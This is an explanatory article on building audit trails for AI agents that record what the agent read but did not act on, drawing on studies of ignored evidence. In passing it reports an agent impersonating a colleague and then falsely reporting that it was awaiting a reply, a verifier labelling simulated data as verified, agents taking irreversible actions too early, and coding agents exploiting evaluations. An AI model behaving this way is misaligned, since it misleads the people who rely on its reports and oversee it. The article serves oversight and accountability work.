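# Logging what an AI agent reads but does not act on: ignored data and rejected trades in audit trails

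## How an agent turns data into decisions, and what usually gets recorded

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, reads the results and chooses the next step. Coding agents write and test software this way, research agents collect sources, and trading agents place orders in financial markets. An audit trail is a time-ordered record that lets someone other than the operator reconstruct and judge what the agent did. People usually think of it as a list of actions, such as emails sent or shares bought.

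An agent reads far more than it acts on. It opens pages it never mentions, dismisses warnings, and considers trades it then drops. Investigators need a record of this material when something goes wrong. For example, an agent might buy a share despite public bad news about the company. The operator should fix the data supply if the news never reached the model, but that won't help if the model received the news and bought anyway.

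### The agent loop

A language model on its own only writes text. The program around it, called the harness, builds the model's input, runs the tools and stores the state of the work. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of 30 design decisions, treats the model's reply as "a request, not a decision". An order therefore goes to market only if the harness carries out the request.

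OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, follows the usual sequence, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes in detail. The harness first assembles the context, which is the full input the model receives at one step. For Codex, this includes standing instructions, tool definitions, facts about the working environment and the user's request. The model then writes its reasoning, followed by either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the context and queries the model again. This cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call, and a single request can lead to hundreds of calls. The run's trajectory is the ordered sequence of contexts, model outputs, tool calls and tool outputs.

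The context grows with every cycle, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) therefore checks the context's size after each tool result and, above a threshold, compacts it by replacing the history with something shorter. Codex also compacts long conversations, and its replacement includes an encrypted item that the operator cannot read. A fact the model received at step 5 may survive at step 50 only in compressed form, or not at all, so any statement about what an agent had in its context needs to specify the step.

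The model's reasoning is also only partly visible. Codex receives a summary of it and encrypted content that OpenAI's servers can decrypt at the next step. A company that runs the agent can store the summary but cannot read the encrypted content, so it can establish only that the model did not mention a piece of data in the readable text.

### What the tool returned and what the model received

Tool output goes to the harness, not directly to the model. The part that the harness puts into the context is the delivered output. The two can differ greatly because long outputs cost money and take up space in the context.

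The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) keeps a command's output word for word only if it is no longer than 100 characters. For longer outputs, the model receives a line count, and outputs of more than 8,000 characters are saved to scratch files. One test run could fill 30,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), which a summary usually reduces to fewer than 100. Summarizing and offloading outputs let typical sessions run for 30 to 40 turns before the context overflows, up from 15 to 20. The model can read an offloaded output only by opening the file.

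Cutting tool results at a fixed length can keep evidence from the model. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) studied an agent that diagnoses computer faults from detailed records of operating-system activity. Across 720 runs, its harness shortened 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, although the largest context filled only 5.75% of the available space. Because the harness cut each result at a fixed length, whether a field reached the model depended on its position in the text. One list reached the model in 4.7% of 742 calls, and a neighbouring list in 99.3%. When the same rule was applied to a larger recording from a real deployment, none of the 128 records in the class that held the evidence reached the model.

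The cut did not always lead to a wrong answer. In a controlled test, the agent named the right culprit in 15 of 15 runs with the cut and in 14 of 15 without it. The agent could reach the answer another way in that test, but the cut raised the median number of tool calls from 53 to 68. Sehgal and colleagues examined one harness in one domain, and they leave open how far the cuts explain the agent's poor accuracy on other faults.

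Harnesses vary widely in how much tool output they cut. Of seven agent frameworks that Sehgal and colleagues surveyed, two cut output by position in the same way, one of them down to 500 characters, while three did not cut it at all. SWE-agent, a research system for coding, allows 100,000 characters per output by default. *TurnCost* (2026) finds that this limit affects only the very longest outputs because the system's tools already return concise results. The paper also shows that the way output is cut affects the agent's next action. When the shortened output came with guidance, 76.9% of next actions narrowed the query, compared with 44.0% when it came without guidance.

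Data can also be lost without being shortened. Some harnesses start simple reads before the model has finished its reply. In one failure that Joshi lists, the provider refuses the reply after such a read has run, and the harness sends the model a message that the read never ran. Findings can also be lost between cooperating agents. In a campaign with 554 worker agents, Sehgal and colleagues counted 98 that passed nothing on to the stage that wrote the verdict, where they looked the same as agents that had found nothing.

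A run log normally holds the text the model received, so an auditor cannot tell from the log what was dropped before reaching the model.

### Five fates of a piece of data

In an invented trading run, an agent's news tool returns 12 items, and the harness delivers 8 of them. One of the 8 is a profit warning (a public notice that earnings will fall short of expectations) about company A. The agent buys 200 shares of A at $50 and never mentions the warning. It considers buying 100 shares of B at $80, reads a filing about a lawsuit, and decides not to buy. It then proposes to buy 400 shares of C at $25, but a position limit (a fixed cap on the size of a holding) blocks the order before it reaches the broker.

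Any piece of data that might have borne on these decisions met one of five fates.

| Fate | In the invented run | Trace in a log of executed trades |
|---|---|---|
| Never fetched | Any news that the agent's tools did not retrieve | None |
| Fetched but not delivered | The 4 items that the harness held back | None |
| Delivered and never mentioned | The profit warning about A | None |
| Mentioned and dismissed | No case; the warning would be one if the agent had called it old news and bought anyway | None |
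| Used | Whatever prompted the purchase of A; the filing that led the agent to decline B | The purchase of A, without its grounds; nothing for B |

Unused evidence is delivered output that bears on a decision but did not visibly change it, whether or not it appears in the model's text. The lawsuit filing changed a decision, so it is not unused evidence. It is still missing from the log, like the profit warning, because the decision was not to trade. Even data that an agent used shows up in a log of actions only if it led to an action, and then only by implication.

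The whole log of executed trades for this run is one line: bought 200 shares of A at $50. Someone who has only that line cannot answer these questions:

- Which 12 items did the news tool return, and by what rule did the harness drop 4 of them?
- Was the profit warning in the context when the model wrote the order for A?
- If so, did the model overlook it or judge it unimportant?
- Did the agent consider any other trades, and at what sizes and prices?
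- Did it look into B and turn it down, or never look at B at all?
- Did the model, a fixed rule, a person or the broker stop the purchase of C?
- Did the agent respond to the block by trying again with smaller orders?
- What would B and C have gained or lost?

A log of every tool call would record more about C, because the agent requested that order. It might also show that the agent opened a filing, but it still wouldn't record B as a trade, because declining to buy requires no call.

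### What an auditor needs

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. The goal is accountability, which means an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and assign responsibility for violations. Auditability means the system produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is the work of reconstructing behaviour from that evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. Even if an operator is willing to answer for its trading agent and hires a capable auditor, the auditor may be unable to reach a verdict if the system kept only the line about A.

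For Nian and colleagues, a defensible verdict must include the action, its context, whether it complied, which component was responsible, and what protects the record against alteration. A log entry alone does not supply these. If the log shows that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the returned data, the action is "covered" but not "recoverable". Context can also be missing. In their example, an agent sends an email with a person's approval, but the log omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier version, so the auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the policy or got around it.

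They also prove a small result about missing fields. If a computer needs a certain field to check a rule, and that field is absent from every recorded step that could bear on the rule, the result is undecidable rather than "comply" or "violate", however many other events the log contains. Suppose the invented agent may not buy a share within a day of a profit warning unless a person approves. The line about A shows neither the news nor an approval, so nobody can tell from that log whether the purchase broke the rule.

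Their measure of coverage counts actions: tool calls, file operations, database queries, approvals and hand-overs to other agents. The decision to decline B is not one of these, so a log could get a full score for action coverage without recording why the agent declined it. An audit of ignored data and rejected trades therefore needs a wider record than this measure requires.

### Audit trails and debugging logs

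*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) defines a log broadly as any record that an AI system generates in use, including model inputs and outputs, tool outputs, and metadata such as times and error codes. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities. It sets a stricter requirement for an *audit trail*, which must also allow someone to reconstruct and examine the events that led to an operation, from inception to result.

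*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls for a record that reveals tampering and includes approvals and waivers as separate entries, with reasons, rather than leaving them in email. It notes that the tools teams use to track their models mostly serve developers. The paper's own scheme covers a model's training, release and monitoring rather than each step of an agent's run, but the difference between debugging and auditing applies to agents too. A developer can often reproduce a bug and may need only a sample of runs, while an auditor arrives later, may have to examine a run that was not sampled, and must satisfy people who do not trust the operator.

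In practice, the auditor often has only what the monitoring software kept. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for monitoring data and still in development, advises toolmakers not to record instructions, inputs or outputs by default. Tool-call arguments and results are also opt-in. It cites storage costs, regulation and the need for separate access rules for user data. With these defaults, a trace of the invented run could show that the agent called its news tool and how long the call took, but none of the content of the 12 items.

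Anthropic's monitoring documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes similar defaults. Tracing is off until an administrator turns it on, and it then redacts user prompts, tool inputs and tool content unless further settings include them. Even with those settings, it truncates each recorded piece of tool output at 60 KB by default and notes the original length. A tool call that raises an error produces no tool-output event.

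Other products collect this content unless someone turns collection off. The *Data Privacy* page of Sentry, a software monitoring company, lists prompts, model responses, tool arguments and tool results among the data its agent integrations collect by default. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, has a setting that includes tool inputs and outputs in traces, and its code on GitHub shows that the setting was originally "True" by default. A research tool in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) records more, saving the complete context before each model call.

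Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that logging methods commonly keep inputs, results and running times, while fewer keep the agent's reasoning or the permissions behind its actions. Where the reasoning is missing, later analysis can only infer it. They also warn that a detailed log is not necessarily sufficient evidence. For example, *Harness or Model?* (2026) tested whether tightening the limit on tool output to 30,000 bytes would change a coding agent's performance. Its archive kept only a 2,000-character preview of each tool result. None of the nearly 8,000 results inspected was longer than the preview, so the paper could not establish whether the limit had ever cut anything. It now reports the test as an inconclusive pilot.

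## How often agents read decisive information and do not use it

In the invented trading run, the model received the profit warning about company A, but the warning had no visible effect on the purchase. Three studies from 2026 measured how often real agents fail to use such information. One searched failed runs for evidence against the error, another placed task solutions where agents would come across them, and the third tracked a known correct value through each run. They counted different things, so their percentages do not combine into a single rate. None studied trading agents, but a later section looks at facts missing from trading agents' reports.

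### Contrary evidence in 95 failed runs

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues at Villanova University studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. All but seven came from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts at question-answering tasks.

Wang and colleagues describe each failure with an *episode record*, whereas analyses of failed runs usually name a symptom, or the agent and step at fault. The record contains the origin of the error, the requirements it broke, the links through which it spread, any detections and responses, the visible failure, the scale of the assessment, and the remaining uncertainty. A written protocol turns the record into 38 fields, one of which covers evidence against the error.

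A run from a simulated software company illustrates the record. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The error originated in the decision to rename the account and spread through the misdirected message to the agent's belief that it had asked Turner. Two observations showed evidence of the mistake, but the record's fields for detection and response are empty.

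In 68 of the 95 failed runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure became visible. Agents acted on it in only 7 of those runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For example, a verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the affected gyms as verified. The remaining run presumably falls under the protocol's fourth value, which is for evidence that no agent saw.

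Errors usually entered early. In the Who&When runs, the median error originated 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between origin and visible failure was 67% of the run's length. In 32 of the 68 runs, the contrary evidence was already in the trajectory when the error entered. An auditor who reads only the last few steps would often miss both the error's origin and the contrary evidence.

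An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs, and there was some response in 34, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused it.

The main weakness is that Claude, Anthropic's language model, annotated every run, and the paper gives no figure for agreement with human annotators. Each instance of Claude read the whole trajectory first, including how the run ended, and hindsight can make a contradiction look more obvious than it was. In 52 of 88 runs, the paper's origin for the error was within one step of the step that human annotators had marked as decisive, but this comparison tests where errors began, not whether agents ignored evidence.

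The sample was not random, and it mixed very different systems. Contrary evidence appeared in 90% of Magentic-One's runs and 64% of CaptainAgent's, which are shorter and so give such evidence fewer chances to appear. Some Magentic-One runs also ended in a harness crash, so ignored evidence may not fully explain those failures.

### Planted solutions

Annotators can disagree about whether a piece of evidence was decisive. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues avoided this problem in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (April 2026) by planting a complete solution in each task's environment across three benchmarks. For Terminal-Bench (command-line work) and SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software), they put a file called solution.sh in the agent's working directory. For AppWorld (everyday tasks in simulated apps), they added a command documented as one that "returns the complete solution to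 this task".

An attempt counts as a *discovery* if one of the agent's commands brings the planted solution into its context, and as an *interaction* if one of its commands refers to that solution, for example to open or run it. With n attempts at a task, of which d are discoveries, the first metric is:

discovery@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, all miss the solution, so discovery@k is the probability that at least one of them finds it. Interaction@k uses the same formula, with d replaced by the number of attempts that interact. If 2 of 10 attempts interact, interaction@1 is 0.20 and interaction@5 is about 0.78. The value at k = 1 matters most to an auditor because an operator usually runs a task once.

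Engländer and colleagues ran each of their main models 10 times on every task: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7, and further-trained versions of Cohere's Command A Reasoning. The table gives discovery@1, then interaction@1, in per cent.

| Model | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning | 81.2 / 37.1 | 98.2 / 17.4 | 97.5 / 0.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 78.6 / 49.9 | 53.4 / 5.9 | 100.0 / 0.3 |
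| Command A Reasoning, trained on terminal tasks | 79.7 / 50.3 | 93.9 / 14.8 | 90.8 / 6.3 |

The solutions therefore improved success rates little where agents did not use them. With the solutions available, gpt-oss-120b's success rate rose from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench, but only from 45.9% to 46.9% on SWE-Bench.

A discovery on Terminal-Bench or SWE-Bench may mean only that the solution file's name appeared in a directory listing. In that case, the agent ignored a lead but had never read the solution. AppWorld is closer to the profit warning because the agent had read in the documentation what the command would return. AppWorld also had the lowest interaction rates.

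On SWE-Bench, adding a dedicated file editor to the basic command line lowered interaction in every comparison. For gpt-oss-120b, the interaction rate fell from 16.0% to 8.4% in the SWE-agent harness and from 17.4% to 11.3% in Terminus, a simpler harness. Engländer and colleagues conjecture that an agent with an editor starts editing before it has examined its surroundings.

With more reasoning, gpt-oss-120b interacted with a larger share of its discoveries on two of the three task sets. On Terminal-Bench, the share rose from 17.65% at the low reasoning setting to 36.68% at medium and 45.69% at high. It rose similarly on SWE-Bench but stayed near zero on AppWorld. A prompt to investigate every discovered file also raised interaction on Terminal-Bench, from 23.1% to 37.1%, and improved results on the original tasks, which had no planted solutions. Changing the file's name made almost no difference,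 even when the new name was an instruction to read the file first.

An agent might also leave a planted solution unused because it suspects a trap. To test this, Engländer and colleagues used GLM-4.7 to classify every attempt in which the agent found the solution but did not interact with it, based on the agent's reasoning and actions in the three turns after each discovery. They found no cases of suspicion when either gpt-oss-120b or GLM-4.7 was the agent. On SWE-Bench, the agents did not mention the solution in more than 96% of these attempts. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b did not mention it in 50.0% of them, mentioned it without planning to investigate in 44.6%, and said it preferred its own approach in 4.9%.

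In a manual check of 50 classifications, the judge's supporting evidence was correct in every case. However, the judge had access only to written reasoning, and a model may process text without mentioning it. Distinguishing data that a model weighed from data that it missed requires other tests, such as changing the data and running the decision again.

Agents could use the solutions when prompted to consider them. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b's interaction rate rose from 37.1% to 53.3% when it was asked, at the moment of discovery, whether anything it had seen might be relevant, and to 95.0% when it was explicitly told to run the file.

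### Newer models

The rates in the table may not hold for newer models. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) notes that frontier coding agents often exploit how evaluations are set up, and cites cases of models finding leaked solutions. Opening a planted answer can also count as cheating, so the experiment does not cleanly distinguish models that overlooked the answer from models that chose not to cheat.

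Two later studies avoid this difficulty because the agent was supposed to use the information. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on pairs of tasks that differed in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and stop in the other. In one task where the agent should stop, a file's description gave its version as 2024 while the official registry listed 2025. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the 17 models stayed below 50%. Some agents took an irreversible step, such as cancelling a flight, before they recognized the reason to stop. Failures also include agents that stopped unnecessarily or never found the reason to stop, so the scores do not measure how often agents ignored evidence.

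Li and Zhao (2026), in *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, gave an agent 540 questions that each described one scientific paper to find. They called the model through the name "gpt-5.6-luna", but their records do not confirm which version answered. With keyword search, the right paper appeared in the agent's search results on 476 questions. On 277 of those, the agent never tried to look inside the paper and gave a wrong answer. The paper's position in the list was only part of the reason, because the agent did not inspect the paper in 47.4% of cases where it first appeared among the top five results. The agent had seen only a pointer to the evidence, like a file name in a directory listing, and not the contents.

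The agents in *From Evidence to Action* (2026) did respond to evidence. Changing a record so that it ruled out an action made them 54.5 to 70.0 percentage points less likely to act.

### Computed, seen and answered

The most exact measurements come from a setting in which software can recognize the right answer. PHREEQC is a program that simulates the chemistry of water, and it gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, gave agents 158 multiple-choice questions that they had to answer by writing and running PHREEQC simulations. The researchers then re-ran all 11,007 simulations from 5,773 trajectories and searched every tool result for the correct value. For the 137 questions with numeric answers, this labels each run without a human or model judge:

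- **Computed** (the paper's term is "build"): did any of the agent's simulations print the correct value?
- **Seen** ("exposure"): if so, did that value reach the agent in a tool result?
- **Answered** ("closure"): if so, did the agent choose the option with that value?

Each rate applies only to the runs that passed the previous step. If the three rates are p, s and c, accuracy equals p × s × c plus the share of runs that reached the correct answer without seeing the value, for instance by guessing. The share of all runs in which the agent saw the correct value but gave a different answer is p × s × (1 − c). The last column of the table shows this share, calculated from the published rates.

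| Model | How the harness delivered the simulator's report | Computed | Seen | Answered | Saw it, answered otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | In the context | 52.6% | 98.6% | 94.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | As a file, with an index | 54.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | In the context | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | As a file, with an index | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% | 10.0% |
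| GPT-5.4 | In the context | 73.7% | 96.0% | 99.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | As a file, with an index | 80.0% | 91.2% | 89.0% | 8.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | As a file, with an index | 86.9% | 98.9% | 98.0% | 1.7% |

How the harness delivered the report strongly affected the GPT models. When the report was in a file, they did not open it in 42% to 60% of runs and usually read a second file that they had told the simulator to write. That file held the same value with more digits. In one run, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the second file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 cut off the extra digits and chose 2.750, which was wrong. The last column therefore includes runs in which the agent misused the correct value as well as runs in which it overlooked it.

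To isolate the effect of delivery, Zhang and colleagues stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation on each of 131 questions, then continued from the same point with the report delivered each way. Over three repeats, accuracy was 71.2% with the report in the context and 61.8% with it in a file. An instruction to round correctly did not help. When an instruction named the report as the authoritative source, all three GPT models gave the correct answer about 99% of the time once they had seen the value.

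The labels can be wrong because a matching number can belong to a different quantity. This explained five of the six disagreements when the researchers read 58 numeric runs by hand. The study covers only one simulator, and the GPT models ran without an explicit reasoning setting. The method also requires a correct answer that software can find by searching for a number, so it would not work for a profit warning that supplies no such number.

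### What failed runs leave out

Zhang and colleagues included successful runs, so they can report how often agents saw the right value and gave a different answer. Every run in the 95-run study failed, so it shows only how common unused evidence is among failures. An operator who finds unused evidence in a log needs to know how often runs with such evidence fail, and calculating that rate requires data on successful runs too.

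A sample of failed runs cannot show whether unused contrary evidence predicts failure, because that also depends on how often successful runs contain it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs fail and 63 of the failures contain such evidence, a share close to the 60 in 95 that Wang and colleagues found. If 90 of the 900 successful runs also contain it, 41% of runs with unused evidence fail, compared with 4% of the others, and ignoring evidence is a strong warning sign. If 567 of the successful runs contain it, the failure rate is 10% with or without it, and finding it in a log does not help predict failure.

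Wang and colleagues looked for evidence against a known error, but a successful run may contain no such error. A fair comparison with successful runs therefore needs a definition of relevant evidence that annotators can apply without knowing how the run ended.

Another kind of fault shows why failed runs should be compared with successful ones. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 coding runs for hallucinated tool calls, which rest on false assumptions about the agent's environment. These calls appeared in 46.6% of failed runs but also in 32.3% of successful ones, so the rate in failed runs alone is weak evidence that they cause failure.

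### Why most unused data is rightly unused

Agents must read a lot of material before they can tell that they don't need it. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) had two researchers label every step of 96 runs by web-browsing agents. Only 25.2% of steps and 42.5% of visited pages contained anything needed to trace or check the final answer. The rest were navigation, abandoned searches and failed attempts. The researchers agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.80 for steps and 0.88 for pages).

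*Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) separated harmless neglect from potentially harmful neglect on a larger scale and with a newer model, gpt-6-luna. It examined 8,000 successful and failed attempts at SWE-Bench Verified tasks in which a memory system gave the agent notes from earlier work. A language model judged whether each note was relevant, contained anything new to the agent, and influenced a later action. On average, between 71.5% and 98.6% of the notes in a delivery were irrelevant, depending on the memory system, so ignoring them was correct.

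Agents left between 51.3% and 79.7% of the relevant notes unused. Some of these notes only repeated what the agent already knew, so ignoring them did no harm. But in two of the three memory systems, roughly half of the unused relevant notes contained something new, and in the third, 90% did.

It is less clear whether agents lost anything by ignoring the new material. Success rates with memory stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the 73.0% the agent achieved without it. Of the 714 notes that agents did act on, 421 helped and 16 did harm, which suggests that some of the ignored notes would also have helped. But agents may have picked the most useful notes, and the judge could not determine the effect of 213 of the 714.

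Of the attempts in which a note helped, 23.2% still failed, so the outcome of a run is a poor guide to whether the agent used its information well.

Forcing agents to read more does not reliably improve their answers. Li and Zhao added a rule that made their search agent inspect an unread paper before it could search again or answer. The agent made 27.4% more calls to inspect papers, but the number of questions on which it tried to inspect the right one rose only from 191 to 199. It gained 60 correct answers and lost 60 others, so its accuracy stayed at 24.6%.

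## Recording what the model was shown

The PHREEQC researchers could search every tool result, so they could count how often an agent saw the right value but gave a different answer. To get the same count for a live agent, an operator must save the tool results during the run. Rerunning a chemistry simulation a year later gives the same output, but repeating a news search an hour later may return different items.

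### The fields of one read

A read is a tool call that brings in information, such as the news search in the invented trading run. The harness should record reads because the tool has no access to the context, and the model may never receive the full raw output (the output exactly as it reached the harness). For each read, the harness should store ten fields.

| Field | What the harness stores | Why an auditor needs it |
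|---|---|---|
| Call identifier | A unique label that appears on the request, the result and every later copy of the result | To connect entries written by different parts of the software |
| Arguments | The exact query, filters and limits | To check whether the agent searched for company A at all |
| Time | When the call went out and when the result came back | To place the read before or after the order |
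| Source version | The edition of a document, or the state of a database at that moment | To detect later changes, such as a corrected news story |
| Raw output | Everything the tool returned | To see what was available |
| Delivered output | The text that went into the model's input | To see what the model received |
| Delivery rule | The name, settings and version of the rule that cut or summarized the output | To explain any difference between raw and delivered output, and to find other reads with the same fault |
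| Position in the context | Which model calls had the delivered output in their input, and in which message | To check that the text was still there when the model decided |
| Model version | The model name that the operator requested and the name that the provider returned | To know which model made the decision |
| Prompt version | The standing instructions in force | To check whether the instructions told the agent to disregard such material |

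The log also needs entries for reads that fail or return nothing. If the news search ends in an error, the agent may trade without any news. An auditor must be able to tell that case from a search that found nothing and from one the agent never ran.

The two model names can differ because a provider may change the model behind a name.

### Why raw and delivered output need separate copies

Suppose the harness withholds 4 of 12 news items from the model. If the operator keeps only the raw output, the log will contain all 12, and an auditor would reasonably assume that the model received them all. The operator will therefore sometimes blame the model for the harness's mistakes. If the operator keeps only the delivered output, there will be no record of the 4 withheld items.

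To reduce storage costs, an operator can keep the raw output and the delivery rule, and recompute the delivered output when someone asks for it. This works if the rule is a fixed cut, such as "keep the first 8 items", and the operator also keeps the version of the software that applied it. If a language model wrote a summary, the harness has to save the summary itself, because the same model may write a different one the next time.

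The complete request that the harness sent to the model is the strongest evidence of what the model received. A separate file of delivered output is weaker evidence because the harness also produces that file, and a bug could make it differ from the request. Joshi lists a bug that only the request would reveal, in which the harness reports to the model that a completed read never ran. To avoid saving the whole history again at every step, the harness can store each message once and keep an ordered list of message identifiers for each model call.

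### A record of the news call

Here is a possible record of the news call in the invented run. The items are labeled n1 to n12, and n5 is the profit warning about company A, published at 12:05 that day.

```json
{
  "call_id": "call-07",
  "tool": "news_search",
  "arguments": {"companies": ["A", "B", "C"], "max_age_hours": 24},
  "called_at": "2026-03-02T14:41:07Z",
  "returned_at": "2026-03-02T14:41:08Z",
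  "source_version": "newswire index, 2026-03-02T14:40:00Z",
  "raw_output": {
    "file": "raw/call-07.json",
    "items": ["n1", "n2", "n3", "n4", "n5", "n6",
              "n7", "n8", "n9", "n10", "n11", "n12"]
  },
  "delivered_output": {
    "file": "delivered/call-07.txt",
    "items": ["n1", "n2", "n3", "n4", "n5", "n6", "n7", "n8"]
  },
  "delivery_rule": {"name": "keep_first_items", "limit": 8, "version": 3},
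  "in_context": [
    {"model_call": "m5", "message": 9, "form": "full"},
    {"model_call": "m6", "message": 9, "form": "full"}
  ],
  "model": {"requested": "model-x", "answered": "model-x-2026-02-10"},
  "prompt_version": "trader-14"
}
```

The harness can determine where the output appears in the context only as the run continues, so it would write each "in_context" line as a new entry with the same call identifier instead of editing an old one.

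Suppose the order record shows that model call m6 produced the order for A at 14:42:30. The auditor finds n5, the profit warning, among the delivered items and reads its text in the delivered file. The "in_context" list shows that message 9 of m6 contained that text in full. The warning was therefore in the model's input when it wrote the order, so the operator can rule out the news supply and the harness as causes. The auditor cannot tell from the record whether the model gave the warning any weight.

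Small changes to the record would lead to different conclusions:

| If the record showed | The auditor could conclude |
|---|---|
| n5 missing from the raw output | The search did not return the warning, so the fault lies in the query, the tool or the source |
| n5 in the raw output but not in the delivered output | The harness held the warning back under its 8-item limit |
| n5 delivered, but "form" is "summary" for m6 | The model had the warning only if the summary mentioned it |
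| n5 delivered, but no entry for m6 | The warning had left the context before the model wrote the order |
| Raw output only | Nothing about whether the model received the warning |

### Where the link between raw and delivered output breaks

The invented record is simple because the harness drops whole items and the order follows within two minutes. In longer runs, an auditor can lose track of a piece of text in several ways.

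The most common problem is truncation, which can happen twice. The harness may shorten an output before the model receives it, and the monitoring software may shorten it again before saving it. Claude Code's traces, for example, have a 60 KB limit, according to Anthropic's documentation. Suppose a tool returns 90 KB of news, the model receives all of it, and a profit warning is in the last 10 KB. An auditor who searches the trace will not find the warning and may wrongly conclude that the model never had it. The trace notes the original length, so the auditor can tell that text is missing but cannot recover it from the trace. Tool arguments can also be truncated. One tool event in Anthropic's documentation cuts individual argument strings at 512 characters, so a long search query would lose its end.

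Compaction also breaks the link, because it replaces message 9 and many others with a summary. The harness should save the summary's text, the identifiers of the messages it replaced, and the step when this happened. Anthropic's add-ins for Excel, Word, PowerPoint and Outlook record compaction as its own entry in the trace, so an auditor can at least see when it occurred. If the replacement is an encrypted item, as in Codex, nobody outside the provider can check whether it includes the warning.

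When a harness moves a long output to a file, the delivered output is only a pointer, such as the file's name or an index. If the agent later opens lines 1 to 40 of the file, that is a second read with its own raw and delivered output. Its record needs the line range, the file's version, and the identifier of the call that created the file. In Claude Code, when an agent rereads an unchanged file, the tool returns something other than the file's text, and the trace contains no output event. The auditor then has to find the earlier read and check whether its text was still in the context.

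The trading agent might delegate the news search to a sub-agent, which reads all 12 items and reports that the news on A is "mixed". The profit warning would then be in the sub-agent's context but not in the context of the agent that placed the order. A log that pools both agents' reads under one run would wrongly show the warning as delivered to the trading agent. Every context therefore needs an agent identifier, and the log should record the sub-agent's report as a separate tool output. Claude Code places a sub-agent's calls under the parent's tool call in the trace, which preserves the connection between the two agents. An auditor must still compare the report with the sources to find what it left out.

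Nian and colleagues point out that a trace normally lists what each step did but not what it relied on, so an auditor has to infer the dependencies. The call identifiers and "in_context" entries narrow the possibilities to the texts available to the model at that step.

### Five dimensions of an auditable record

An auditor can use the framework in *Auditable Agents* to test whether a record like this is good enough. Nian and colleagues derive its five dimensions from the five parts of a defensible verdict and give each dimension measures that the auditor can calculate.

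| Dimension | Auditor's question | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action coverage and record fidelity |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases that the record shows; amount of activity in the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Can the record decide whether the agent complied? | Share of rules that the record can decide |
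| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to the person or system that started them |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | A scale: no protection, append-only, hash-chained (each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before), signed |

The dimensions depend on one another. If an auditor suspects that someone has altered the record, they cannot rely on the other four dimensions. Nobody can check a rule against actions or phases that the record omits.

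Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that have at least one field in the record. Record fidelity measures how complete those entries are. For each covered action, the auditor calculates the fraction of required fields that are in the record, then averages these fractions across all covered actions.

The four relevant actions in the invented run are the news search, the reading of the filing about B, the order for A and the blocked order for C. Suppose each action requires four fields: the tool's name, the time, the arguments and the result.

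| Log | Action coverage | Record fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| The one line about A, which lacks a time | 25% | 75% |
| Names and times of all four calls | 100% | 50% |
| All four fields, but only for the two orders | 50% | 100% |
| All four fields for all four actions | 100% | 100% |

The second log has perfect coverage but contains no news. The third records the orders in full and omits what the agent read.

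A log can score perfectly on both measures without recording the output delivered to the model. The last log in the table, for example, may hold only the raw result of the news search. If delivered output becomes a fifth required field for the two reads, that log has four of the five fields for each read, and its fidelity falls to 90%. The score depends on which fields are required, and the framework's definition of those fields suits actions better than reads. It covers the fields needed to reconstruct an action's "externally meaningful effect". An ignored profit warning has no external effect, so an operator could leave the search results off the list and still report full fidelity. For an audit of ignored data, the operator has to base the list on what could have changed the decision.

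Lifecycle coverage needs two measures because phases differ in length. A record that shows nine of ten phases could be missing one step or a thousand. Lifecycle coverage also cannot distinguish a run without compaction from one whose compaction was not recorded. Nian and colleagues leave this problem open but suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase.

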